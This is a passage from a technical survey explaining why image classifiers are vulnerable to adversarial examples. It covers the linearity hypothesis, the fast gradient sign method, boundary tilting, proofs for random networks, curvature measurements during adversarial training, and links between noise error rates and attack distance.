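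The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original network, and it holds only with high probability, because one has to estimate p₁ and p₂ from a finite number of noisy copies. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, one can be 99.9% sure only that p₁ is above 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. More noise raises that limit but also makes the pictures harder to recognise. Delattre and colleagues note a persistent gap between the radii that smoothing can certify and the robustness measured with attacks. They narrow it with tighter confidence intervals and a new certificate that takes into account the underlying network's Lipschitz constant.

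## How linear and smooth functions come to be fooled

A linear score has the same slope everywhere, so a jump, kink or sudden drop cannot explain why a linear classifier is fooled. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed that high-dimensional linear classifiers can have adversarial examples because tiny changes to many pixels add up to a large change in the score. They also argued that neural networks are fragile because they are too linear, although the 2013 paper that Goodfellow and Szegedy co-wrote had called the networks highly nonlinear.

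### Small changes that add up

Let the score gap between two classes be w·x + b. A perturbation η changes it by w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ. If an attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε, the best way to raise the gap is to add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative. Every term then equals ε times the absolute weight, and the total change is

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

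No other perturbation of max norm ε raises the gap more, because each term is already as large as it can be. To lower the gap instead, the attacker reverses all the signs.

If a linear function has AlexNet's 150,528 inputs and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, changing an input by ε = 1/255, one level of a stored picture, contributes only about 0.00004. But if every input changes by ε with the same sign as its weight, the gap changes by 150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 5.9. With random signs, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change is √150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 0.015. Choosing the signs therefore makes the change 388 times larger. This factor is √n for n inputs, so the advantage over a random perturbation grows with the number of inputs.

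This function is not steep in the L2 norm. Its slope is 0.01 × 388, or about 3.9 per unit, which is close to the average of 4 that we estimated for AlexNet from the 2013 distortions and an assumed gap of 10. The perturbation has an L2 length of 388/255, or about 1.5. In the max norm, the slope is the sum of the absolute weights, about 1,505, so a gap of 5 disappears before any pixel value has changed by a full level.

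Goodfellow and colleagues compare the effect to "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside a picture. A linear model responds to the signal that lines up with its weights, even if other signals in the picture are much stronger. They add that a stored picture discards any change smaller than one brightness level, so a classifier should not react to such changes.

### The fast gradient sign method

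A network's slope varies from picture to picture, but near a given picture its gradient plays the part of the weights. If the network is close enough to linear there, the same recipe should work with the gradient in place of w. This is the *fast gradient sign method*,

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ),

where J is the cost that training minimises and ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the pixel values. The attacker runs the picture through the network, computes the cost for the correct label, and traces that cost back to the pixels by backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to adjust weights. The attacker then keeps only the sign of each entry, multiplies by ε and adds the result to the picture. This takes one gradient, whereas the 2013 attack ran a whole optimisation for every picture. For a linear classifier with two classes, the method finds the best possible perturbation of its size.

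Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that neural networks are "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation", because designers deliberately make them nearly linear. ReLU and maxout units (a maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions) are easy to train because they are nearly linear, and designers tune sigmoid networks to stay mostly in the middle of the sigmoid, where it is almost straight.

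| Model | Pictures | ε | Error on altered pictures | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, only 3s and 7s | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

They also altered a photograph of a panda with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network GoogLeNet converts it to real numbers. The network labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

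The attack clearly works, but it is weaker evidence for linearity than they suggest. On MNIST, a change of 0.25 in all 784 pixels has an L2 length of 7, about four times the distance at which the 2013 attack fooled the sigmoid networks. They defend this size by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits. The attack succeeds whenever the score gap is negative at the end of the step, which can happen even if the function bends a good deal along the way. The panda is a better test because the step is so small, but it is only one picture.

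"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" uses two experiments with noise to support its argument that the signs of the pixel changes matter. In one, a maxout network trained on digits with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel still had an error rate of 86.2% under attack. In the other, the noise was drawn uniformly from between −0.25 and 0.25, and the error rate was 90.4%. Random noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed set of weights, so a network trained on it rarely sees the kind of change an attacker makes.

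If too much linearity is the problem, a strongly nonlinear model should do better. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* tests this with a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to pictures near a stored centre. With ε = 0.25, its error on altered digits was 55.4%, and it had low confidence when it was wrong. The softmax classifier and the RBF network are both smooth functions, so smoothness can't explain the difference between them. But RBF units generalise poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried deeper models with quadratic units, and every one that was nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high error on its training data. They suspect a tension between making a model easy to train and making it hard to fool.

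### Whether the clean score grows too

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the dot-product argument ignores the size of the clean score the attacker has to overcome. A change of 5.9 is large if that score is 1 and negligible if it is 400. They argue that if the weights and the pixels keep the same distributions as n grows, the clean score w·x also grows in proportion to n, so the ratio of the change to the clean score stays constant.

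They tested this by enlarging the 3s and 7s of MNIST from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplies the number of inputs by about 51. They trained a linear support vector machine at each size, and both had an error rate of 2.7%. Making 99% of the digits cross the decision boundary required an L2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Divided by the square root of the number of pixels, both come to about 0.16 per pixel, so the perturbation was just as visible at the higher resolution.

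Resolution is therefore not the cause. But the clean score grows in proportion to n only if the weights match the picture. Suppose the weights are 0.01 or −0.01 as before, and each pixel value is 0.25 above or below the average.

- If the signs of the weights match those of the pixels, every term of w·x is positive, and the clean score is 0.01 × 0.25 × 150,528, or about 376. A change of 5.9 hardly matters.
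- If the two sets of signs are unrelated, most terms cancel, and the clean score is typically 0.01 × 0.25 × 388, or about 1. A change of 5.9 is then more than enough to reverse it.

Enlarging a digit roughly repeats each pixel and its weight 51 times, so the clean score and the adversarial change grow by the same factor. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument works only if pictures and weights are mostly unrelated, which their derivation does not establish.

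Tanay and Griffin also constructed a high-dimensional problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The pictures are 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is always random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 pictures of each class separated them perfectly, with weights near 0 on the left and near 1 on the right. Moving a black-sided picture to the classifier's boundary requires turning the whole right half grey, and a person would find the resulting picture hard to classify. This refutes the claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, but not their weaker claim that a linear model *can* have them if it has enough inputs.

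Tanay and Griffin's remaining objection is that the perturbations look different. Those that fool linear classifiers on MNIST are easy to see and look like the average 3 minus the average 7, while those that fool GoogLeNet are invisible and look like noise. They conclude that linear models show a weaker version of the phenomenon. But they are comparing different images as well as different models. When both kinds of model were tested on MNIST in 2013, the least regularised linear classifier took about as much distortion to fool as the sigmoid networks.

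### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that the pictures in a dataset vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Suppose a picture has two features, x₁, which is 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and x₂, which is 0 for every picture in the dataset. The score x₁ puts each picture at a distance of 1 from the decision boundary. The score x₁ + 100x₂ gives each picture the same value, but lowering x₂ by slightly more than 0.01 changes a cat's classification to dog.

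The boundary has rotated by 89.4° and now runs almost parallel to the data. Tanay and Griffin call this *boundary tilting*. The function is still linear and the gaps are still 1, but the slope has risen from 1 to 100. No test on pictures from the dataset can detect the change, because those pictures do not vary in the direction that has become steep.

They measure the tilt against the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns a picture to the class whose average picture is closest. Its weights in the example are proportional to (1, 0). To measure how strong the adversarial examples are, they reflect the average cat in the boundary of the classifier being studied. The strength is zero if the reflection lands on the average dog, and close to its maximum of 90° if the reflection barely moves the cat. They prove that when the boundary passes about midway between the two averages, this strength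 equals the angle between the classifier's weights and those of the nearest centroid classifier.

The variation does not have to be exactly zero. For normally distributed data with a variance of 1 in one direction and a millionth in the other, they calculate that tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of the data. The same tilt shrinks typical distances to the boundary to about a sixth of their original size, which is the ratio of the two angles' cosines.

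Tanay and Griffin attribute this tilt in the boundary to overfitting. A direction with little variation can still help to separate a few awkward training pictures, and a weakly regularised classifier will use it. With very strong regularisation, their support vector machines approached the nearest centroid classifier. Some tilt improves accuracy on new pictures, but further tilt only creates stronger adversarial examples. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes another suggestion, that training pictures no longer cause the boundary to move away once the network labels them correctly, so they can remain close to it.

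Tanay and Griffin contrast the tilted boundary with the rational-number comparison of 2013, which they turn into a classifier. It labels a positive number "+" if it is irrational and "−" if it is rational, and reverses the labels for negative numbers. This classifier is practically never wrong, yet it makes mistakes arbitrarily close to every number and is discontinuous everywhere. They ask why training would produce such a strange rule, and a slightly tilted boundary is easier to explain.

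*The dimpled Manifold Model* points out that the mathematical analysis covers only linear classifiers. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends it to deep networks as a conjecture, proposing that training on adversarial examples works by removing the tilt in directions of low variance. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives a related reason that does not depend on linearity. If the pictures of each class lie on a low-dimensional surface, a robust classifier has to be right everywhere within ε of that surface. That region has as many dimensions as the whole space of pictures, but the training data cover only the surface.

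### Misaligned weights

If an attacker alters an image of a cat until it looks like a dog, a classifier that labels it a dog has made no mistake. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, exclude such cases. They assume that the true labels follow a linear rule with weights w* and a trained model has weights ŵ. An attack is *consistent* if it flips the model's label but leaves the true score w*·x unchanged.

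A consistent perturbation must be perpendicular to w*, or the true score would change. Only the part of ŵ that is also perpendicular to w*, written ŵ⊥, can respond to it. For perturbations of L2 length at most ε, a consistent attack on the picture x therefore exists exactly when

ε · ‖ŵ⊥‖ ≥ |ŵ·x|.

In the tilted example, the true weights are (1, 0) and the model's are (1, 100), so ŵ⊥ is (0, 100). A picture with a score of 1 is vulnerable once ε reaches 0.01. If the model's weights are a multiple of the true ones, ŵ⊥ is zero and there is no consistent attack of any size. Something close to this happened in Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white problem, where the classifier learned to ignore the noisy half.

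The condition also makes the role of dimension precise. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian, vary equally in all d directions, and have a typical length of 1. Let m be the cosine of the angle between ŵ and w*. The probability that a random input has a consistent attack within ε is then

2Φ(ε · √(d(1 − m²))) − 1,

where Φ(t) is the share of the bell curve below t standard deviations. With ε = 0.1, a tenth of the typical input length, the formula gives:

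| Inputs d | Cosine m = 0.5 | Cosine m = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 4% |
| 100 | 61% | 11% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 84% |

High dimension magnifies any misalignment but doesn't affect a model that has learned exactly the right weights. This largely reconciles the two earlier positions. A large number of inputs can make a linear model fragile, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued, but it doesn't do so by itself, as Tanay and Griffin argued.

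A model usually can't align exactly with the true weights. Vilucchio and colleagues note that if those weights can take any real value, even the best possible estimate from a finite number of examples stays slightly misaligned. More data helps, and in their calculations the error under consistent attacks falls faster than the error under attacks of all kinds. If the true weights are sparse, or can take only certain values, a model may recover them exactly once it has seen enough examples.

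Real pictures vary much more in some directions than in others. In the Gaussian model, concentrating the variation in a few directions makes a consistent attack less likely to exist for every predictor. Such an attack remains more likely for predictors whose misaligned weights lie in the directions of least variation, as they do after boundary tilting, than for other predictors.

### Random networks that are nearly linear

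The same argument applies to a deep network if the network is linear enough, which has to be shown separately. Researchers have now proved this for networks with random weights. These networks have one output, whose sign is the label, and an adversarial example is a nearby input whose output has the opposite sign.

Daniely and Shacham began this work in 2020 with random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that gradient descent on the input x finds an adversarial example at a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. They conjectured that the result holds without the condition on the widths.

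Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, removed most of that condition for networks with one hidden layer. Their network computes

f(x) = (a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + aₖψ(wₖ·x)) / √k,

where ψ is the activation, each aᵢ is 1 or −1 by coin toss, and the entries of each wᵢ are Gaussian with variance 1/d. They scale the input to length √d. With high probability, the output is then no larger than a constant, and the gradient has a length of roughly constant size. If ψ is smooth, moving the input by one unit changes the gradient by only about 1/√d, again up to logarithmic factors.

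For 150,528 inputs, √d is 388. A step of length 3 is under 1% of the input's length, and it changes the gradient by roughly 3/388, also under 1%, if we ignore constants. The function is nearly linear over that distance. Since the output is only about 1, a step of a few units along the gradient is enough to change the output's sign. The function may be very complicated at distances comparable to 388, but the attacker doesn't need to move that far.

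In Bubeck and colleagues' experiments with one hidden layer, a single gradient step flipped the output's sign in all 10,000 samples once d and k were both above 50. The same happened with up to six hidden layers, although deeper networks had to be larger. Bubeck and colleagues regard their theorems as theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis.

ReLU makes the proof harder, because the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Bubeck and colleagues therefore bound the number of units that switch. By their formula, a given unit has at most about a 1.3% chance of switching for 150,528 inputs and a step of length 1. Each unit contributes little to the gradient, so these switches hardly change it.

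The same distinction applies to a result that seems to contradict the linear explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that trained networks have more linear pieces along the direction of a fast gradient sign attack than along a random direction, and concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. The result does show that a picture and its adversarial example don't lie on the same linear piece. But the number of pieces matters less than how much the slope changes between them. A function with a thousand pieces whose slopes all lie between 3.9 and 4.1 is linear for an attacker's purposes.

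Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers, as long as no layer is extremely narrow compared with the widest. The relative size of the perturbation is again about 1/√d, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with depth. They explain the vulnerability by showing that these networks compute functions very close to linear. In a random linear function of many inputs, the terms of w·x mostly cancel, so the output is much smaller than the slope would allow. The random weights guarantee the unrelated signs described in the discussion of Tanay and Griffin's objection.

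They also show that extreme depth removes the effect. With probability at least 0.9, a random ReLU network with at least d³ layers and suitable widths is so close to constant that its output has the same sign for all inputs of a given length. These inputs all get the same label, so there are no adversarial examples among them. For an input dimension of d = 150,528, d³ is about 3 × 10¹⁵ layers, which is far too many to build, but the theorem shows that adding nonlinear layers does not always make a function more fragile.

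### The proof for smooth convolutional networks

These theorems concern fully connected networks, whereas most image classifiers of the period were convolutional. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove a similar result for random convolutional networks. They assume a fixed number of layers and limit how much the width may change between them. The activation must be twice continuously differentiable with bounded first and second derivatives, which excludes ReLU but allows smooth versions of it.

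Let H be the network's output, x the original input and ∇H the gradient of H with respect to the input. The proof uses three facts, each of which holds with high probability for suitable constants a and C.

1. The output at x is at most a in absolute value.
2. The gradient at x has a length of at least C.
3. Nowhere within a distance of 2a/C does the gradient differ from its value at x by more than C/3.

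Suppose H(x) is positive, and follow the gradient downhill along a path of length 2a/C. The path cannot leave the ball of that radius around x. By the second and third facts, the gradient inside the ball is always at least C − C/3 = 2C/3 long, so H falls by at least 2C/3 per unit of distance. The total fall is at least

(2a/C) · (2C/3) = 4a/3.

The output started at no more than a, so it is now negative and the label has flipped. If H(x) is negative, the same argument works in the direction that increases H.

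For example, if a = 3 and C = 1, the radius is 6. The gradient has length at least 2/3 throughout the ball, so the output falls by at least 4, from at most 3 to at most −1.

A single straight step against the gradient at x also works. By the third fact, the slope along that line never drops below 2C/3 within the ball, so the calculation is unchanged. Daniely and Mehalel's full theorem states that, with probability at least 0.95, one gradient step flips the sign, and the length of this step does not grow with the input's dimension. If most pixel values are well away from zero, the input has a length of about √n, so the step is about 1/√n of that length. They show that even for a random linear function, a much shorter step in any direction would not flip the sign.

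Most of the proof is devoted to the third fact. Daniely and Mehalel bound the change in the gradient by a product of three quantities, which depend respectively on the largest single entry of the gradient, how far each convolution can stretch a vector, and how much the slopes of the activations change. To bound the stretching, they split each convolution into separate frequencies, as Szegedy and colleagues did for AlexNet in 2013. The entries of the gradient shrink as the picture gets larger, because the total is spread over more pixels, while the other two quantities stay bounded. The product is therefore below C/3 for a large enough picture.

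The networks in this theorem are twice continuously differentiable, so, like the sigmoid networks of 2013, they have adversarial examples even though they have no jumps or kinks. Strong nonlinearity isn't necessary either, since the proof depends on the gradient staying nearly constant between the original input and the adversarial example.

### What random weights leave open

A random network has not learned to recognise anything, so its labels are arbitrary, and no person would call either sign the correct one for a given picture. The theorems are about how small a change to the input is enough to change the output. That is only part of what makes adversarial examples surprising, since accurate classifiers have them too.

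"Most networks" in these results means most random draws of the weights. Training doesn't choose weights at random, so it might find the exceptions allowed by a theorem that holds with probability 0.95. At least one kind of training does find weights that resist a single gradient step. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on fast gradient sign examples, and its error under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Bubeck and colleagues note that later work by Madry and colleagues found such networks still vulnerable to attacks that take several steps, so the networks are evidently fragile even when the one-step argument fails.

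Each of the three facts in the 2026 proof could change during training. Training raises the score gaps, so the output may no longer be close to zero. If the gap grows tenfold while the gradient stays the same, the attacker has to move the input ten times as far, and for the proof to hold, the gradient has to stay steady over a ball ten times as wide. Training may also make the gradient larger, which would bring adversarial examples closer, or make it vary more across inputs, which would stop the proof from applying. Training also aligns the weights with the pictures, so the terms of the score no longer cancel as they do when the weights are random.

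The theorems also describe what happens as networks become very large. Bartlett and colleagues require every layer to be wider than a power of the logarithm of the largest width, and in their proof that power is 240 for a network with one hidden layer. If the largest width is 150,528 and we set an unspecified constant to 1, the smallest width would have to be about 10²⁵⁸, which is impossible because it would exceed the largest. Bubeck and colleagues' experiments are better evidence that the effect occurs at ordinary sizes, but those networks were also random.

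Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear after training, and so whether trained networks have adversarial examples for the same reason. Answering that for a particular network requires measuring how much its gradient changes between a picture and the nearest adversarial example.

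## How much a trained network bends within an attack's reach

A trained network's gradient may stay almost constant between a picture and its nearest adversarial example, as it does in random networks, or it may change completely. Szegedy and colleagues' phrase "highly nonlinear" is a good description only if the gradient changes a lot over that distance. Several groups have measured the change, mostly on networks trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

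### Three ways to measure bending

Let ℓ(x) be the network's loss on a picture x with its correct label. The gradient predicts that a perturbation δ will change the loss by δ·∇ℓ(x). The *linearisation error* is the gap between the prediction and the truth,

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, use the largest value of this error over all perturbations of max norm at most ε. They search for it with 50 gradient steps, so their figure is a lower bound on the true maximum.

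*Curvature* is the rate at which the gradient changes. The usual way to describe it is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, whose eigenvalues give the curvature in different directions. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 of them. But the scores of a ReLU network consist of flat pieces, so their second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the kinks, where they don't exist. To capture bending on a larger scale, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, compare gradients a finite distance h apart,

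(∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)) / h,

where z is a direction. If the slope along z is 2 at the picture and 5 half a unit further on, the curvature at that scale is 6.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measure *gradient alignment*, the average cosine between the loss gradient at a picture and the loss gradient at a random point within ε of it in max norm. It is 1 if the loss is linear in that region and about 0 if the two gradients are typically perpendicular. *SORA* (2026) also gives this cosine as a measure of local linearity.

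All three use the loss instead of the scores, and the loss bends even when the scores are linear. Suppose an attack on a linear classifier with two classes, whose loss is log(1 + e^(−gap)), moves the score gap from 10 to −10. The loss rises from about 0.00005 to 10. Extrapolating from the gradient at the start gives a rise of only 0.0009, so the linearisation error is almost 10 even though the score function is linear. The gradient gets longer along the way but keeps its direction, so the alignment is exactly 1. For two classes, alignment is therefore the better guide to whether the scores bend.

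### Before and after adversarial training

Adversarial training generates adversarial examples during training and adjusts the network's weights so that it labels them correctly. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took ResNet-18 networks that had already been trained normally and trained them a little longer on adversarial examples, for 20 passes through CIFAR-10 and 10 through SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They estimated the Hessian's eigenvalues at 100 random test pictures before and after this extra training. It greatly reduced the few large eigenvalues found in the original networks, where the rest were small.

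They also attacked the CIFAR-10 network with perturbations of max norm up to 4/255. The table gives the share of test pictures that each network still labelled correctly. DeepFool repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small gradient steps while keeping the perturbation within the size limit.

| Network | Fast gradient sign, one step | DeepFool | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
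|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.0% | 11.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

For the ordinary network, nearly every picture had an adversarial example within the limit, but a single straight step failed to find one for 38% of them. Having ten classes may explain part of this shortfall, since the gradient of the loss mixes several wrong classes and one step isn't always the best attack even on a linear classifier. It is unlikely to explain all of it, so the ordinary network probably bends noticeably within 4/255. The fine-tuned network, by contrast, is straight enough that 19 more steps gain an attacker only about four percentage points.

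However, the one-step attack moves the picture much further than necessary. Changing all 3,072 values by 4/255 moves it an L2 distance of 0.87, over four times the average distance of 0.195 at which Weng and colleagues fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with the Carlini-Wagner attack. For a smooth function, the linearisation error shrinks roughly with the square of the distance. At a quarter of the distance, the predicted change is a quarter as large, but the error is only about a sixteenth as large. A network can therefore bend a good deal over a distance of 0.87 and still be nearly straight between a picture and its closest adversarial example.

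Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also calculated how curvature affects that distance. Suppose the loss has to rise by c before the label changes, the gradient has length g, and the largest curvature is ν. If the loss is quadratic and the gradient points in the direction of largest curvature, the nearest adversarial example is at a distance of

(g/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1).

With c = 1 and g = 1, the distance is 0.5 when the curvature ν is 4 and 0.33 when ν is 12. As ν approaches zero, the distance approaches c/g, which is 1. Positive curvature makes the loss rise at an increasing rate, so the attacker needs a smaller perturbation.

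They present this as the opposite of the claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are fragile because they are too linear. But the formula compares functions with the same gradient at the picture, so it shows that removing curvature helps if the slope stays the same. A linear function is still fragile if its slope is large relative to the gap. With a gradient of 10, it has an adversarial example at 0.1, closer than for either of the curved functions.

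To test whether lower curvature causes robustness, they trained without adversarial examples and penalised the change in the gradient over a short step in the fast gradient sign direction. Against 20-step PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.0% to 36.3% for ResNet-18 and to 41.4% for a wider network. Full adversarial training reached 43.7% and 45.8%, respectively. This is good evidence that something about the gradient affects robustness, but it doesn't isolate curvature, because a network can also lower the penalty by making all its gradients shorter. Andriushchenko and Flammarion imply this when they contrast the penalty with their own measure, which ignores the gradient's length.

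### When one-step training fails

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every weight update requires a new attack. A one-step attack takes the least computation, and it finds the worst perturbation if the loss is linear within ε. Training against it can therefore fail if the loss becomes nonlinear in that region during training.

Qin and colleagues trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 against attacks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, with ε = 8/255. The linearisation error grew to around 10 in networks trained against one or two steps, but was around 0.1 in those trained against four or more. These figures are for adversarially trained networks only. The linear classifier above also has an error of about 10, so an error that large does not by itself prove that the scores bend. A small error may be partly due to the loss hardly changing.

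Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed a ResNet-18 through one-step training at the same ε, and their evidence is clearer. For about 23 passes through the data, training seemed to work. The multi-step attack never raised the average loss by more than 5% above what the one-step attack achieved. Then, within a single pass, the network changed:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under the one-step attack | 43.5% | 86.7% |
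| Accuracy under the multi-step attack | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The network had become almost immune to the attack it was training on but defenceless against a better one, a form of gradient masking that researchers call *catastrophic overfitting*. The network could then fairly be called highly nonlinear, since the gradient at a picture gave almost no information about the gradient at a random point nearby. But even before the collapse, when the alignment was 0.95, the network mislabelled about 60% of the test pictures under the multi-step attack. So adversarial examples were common both when the network was nearly linear at this scale and when it wasn't.

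The same collapse happened in a network small enough to inspect, with one convolutional layer and only four filters. One filter had become a Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine noise. On a clean image, most of this filter's ReLU units were off. Adding random noise switched nearly half of them on, and each unit that switches changes the gradient.

Suppose the filter feeds 1,000 units with equal output weights, and 10 of them are on for the clean picture and 500 for the noisy one. Even if all 10 stay on, the cosine between the gradients for the two pictures is 10/√(10 × 500), or about 0.14. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set the Laplace filter to zero, the network's alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. The network's scores were continuous throughout, although their gradient jumps at the kinks.

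They also explained why an earlier remedy, starting the one-step attack from a random point, sometimes helps. The random start makes the final perturbation shorter on average, which reduces the linearisation error. Reducing the step from 8/255 to 7/255 without any randomness worked just as well. When training was stopped before the collapse, accuracy under a strong attack was 36.4% with the full step, 45.4% with the shorter step and 45.6% with the random start.

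A more direct remedy is to add one minus the alignment to the training loss. This prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at ε = 32/255, but made training about three times slower. Even without this term, one-step training on ImageNet never collapsed at ε = 2/255 or 4/255, and the alignment declined only gradually.

Qin and colleagues instead trained a network with a penalty on the linearisation error itself and on the change in loss that the gradient predicts. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell from 54.2% under a relatively weak attack to 51.1% under their strongest, while the accuracy of a comparable network with ordinary adversarial training fell from 56.8% to 48.8%. Making the loss more linear therefore reduced the advantage of strong attacks over weak ones, but it did not remove the vulnerability. The network still misclassified about half the images under the strongest attack, including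 some it got wrong without any attack.

### Random directions and the shape of the boundary

Random noise tests a different kind of flatness, whether the decision boundary is flat. If the boundary is a plane at an L2 distance of r from a picture with d pixel values, most of a random step runs parallel to it, as with the noisy digits of 2013, so the step must be about √d · r long to reach the plane.

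Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, separated robustness to noise from robustness to attacks and blamed adversarial examples on classifiers that are not flexible enough for their task. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the comparison to curved boundaries. They let the attacker choose the best perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions, which is random noise when m = 1 and an ordinary attack when m equals d, the number of input dimensions. For a flat boundary, the attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one, so an attacker limited to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs one only about ten times as long.

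A curved boundary can break this rule. To reach the plane, the picture has to move a distance of √(d/m) · r, nearly all of it sideways. If the boundary is a sphere of radius R, it bends away from the plane over that distance by roughly (d/m) · r²/(2R), which is small compared with r only if R is much larger than (d/m) · r/2. Fawzi and colleagues' theorem requires R to be at least about 5 · (d/m) · r, which is 500r for the attacker with 1% of the dimensions. For a single random direction on an ImageNet picture, the minimum R is more than 750,000r, so even slight curvature would violate the condition.

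They tested the rule on four networks, using 1,000 pictures for each. With m at 1% of d, the average ratio of the observed length to the predicted one was:

| Network | Observed length divided by predicted length |
|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.05 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.10 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.04 |

The agreement suggests that the boundaries are nearly flat in most directions, out to about ten times the adversarial distance. The evidence is indirect because Fawzi and colleagues considered the theorem's curvature too hard to estimate and looked at two-dimensional slices instead. In these slices, the boundaries bent very little except where those of two classes met. They also limited an attacker to shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", which gives d/m of about 228. The network labelled the resulting picture "pineapple", although the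 words were invisible in it. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the analysis to sparse, rounding and correlated noise, and again reports accurate predictions.

Flat boundaries can coexist with the strong curvature that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found, because the boundary's shape depends on bending along it, while an attacker also encounters bending across it. For example, if the score gap is tanh(1000 w·x), the boundary is exactly flat, but the gap changes very abruptly across it. In the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the average cosine between the loss gradient and the direction of largest curvature was 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. So much of the strongest bending was across the boundary, where it hardly affects the boundary's shape. Random subspaces would also mostly miss the few directions in which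 the curvature is large.

### The distance to an error and the error rate in noise

If the boundary is flat, one can predict the distance to the nearest adversarial example without running an attack. Suppose Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ causes errors on a share μ of the noisy copies of a picture. If the errors fill the half of space beyond a plane, that plane is at a distance of

−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

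with Φ⁻¹ as in the radius for randomized smoothing. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the example of a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, which puts the plane at a distance of 0.23. On a CIFAR-10 picture, noise of that strength has a typical length of 5.54. An error rate that sounds tolerable thus implies an error 24 times closer than the noisy copies themselves.

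For several networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Ford and colleagues measured the noise level at which each test picture had a 1% error rate, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most pictures, the error it found was about as far away as the formula for a linear model predicts. The adversarially trained network differed most from the prediction, and its errors were further away. Ford and colleagues conclude that the errors are about where a linear model would put them, so no strange property of the boundary is needed to explain them.

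Individual pictures fit the formula less well. For one CIFAR-10 picture, the network labeled 0.21% of noisy copies "frog" at σ = 0.04. The formula gives a distance of 0.11 (the paper prints 0.081), and the attack found an error at 0.159. For a picture of a panda, it labeled 0.1% of the copies "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts a distance of 0.246, and the attack found that label at 0.189. But another attack on the same panda produced the label "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024. If everything beyond a plane at that distance were "indri", about 38% of the noisy copies would have received that label. Unless that many did, the "indri" region must be narrow or strongly curved near this picture.

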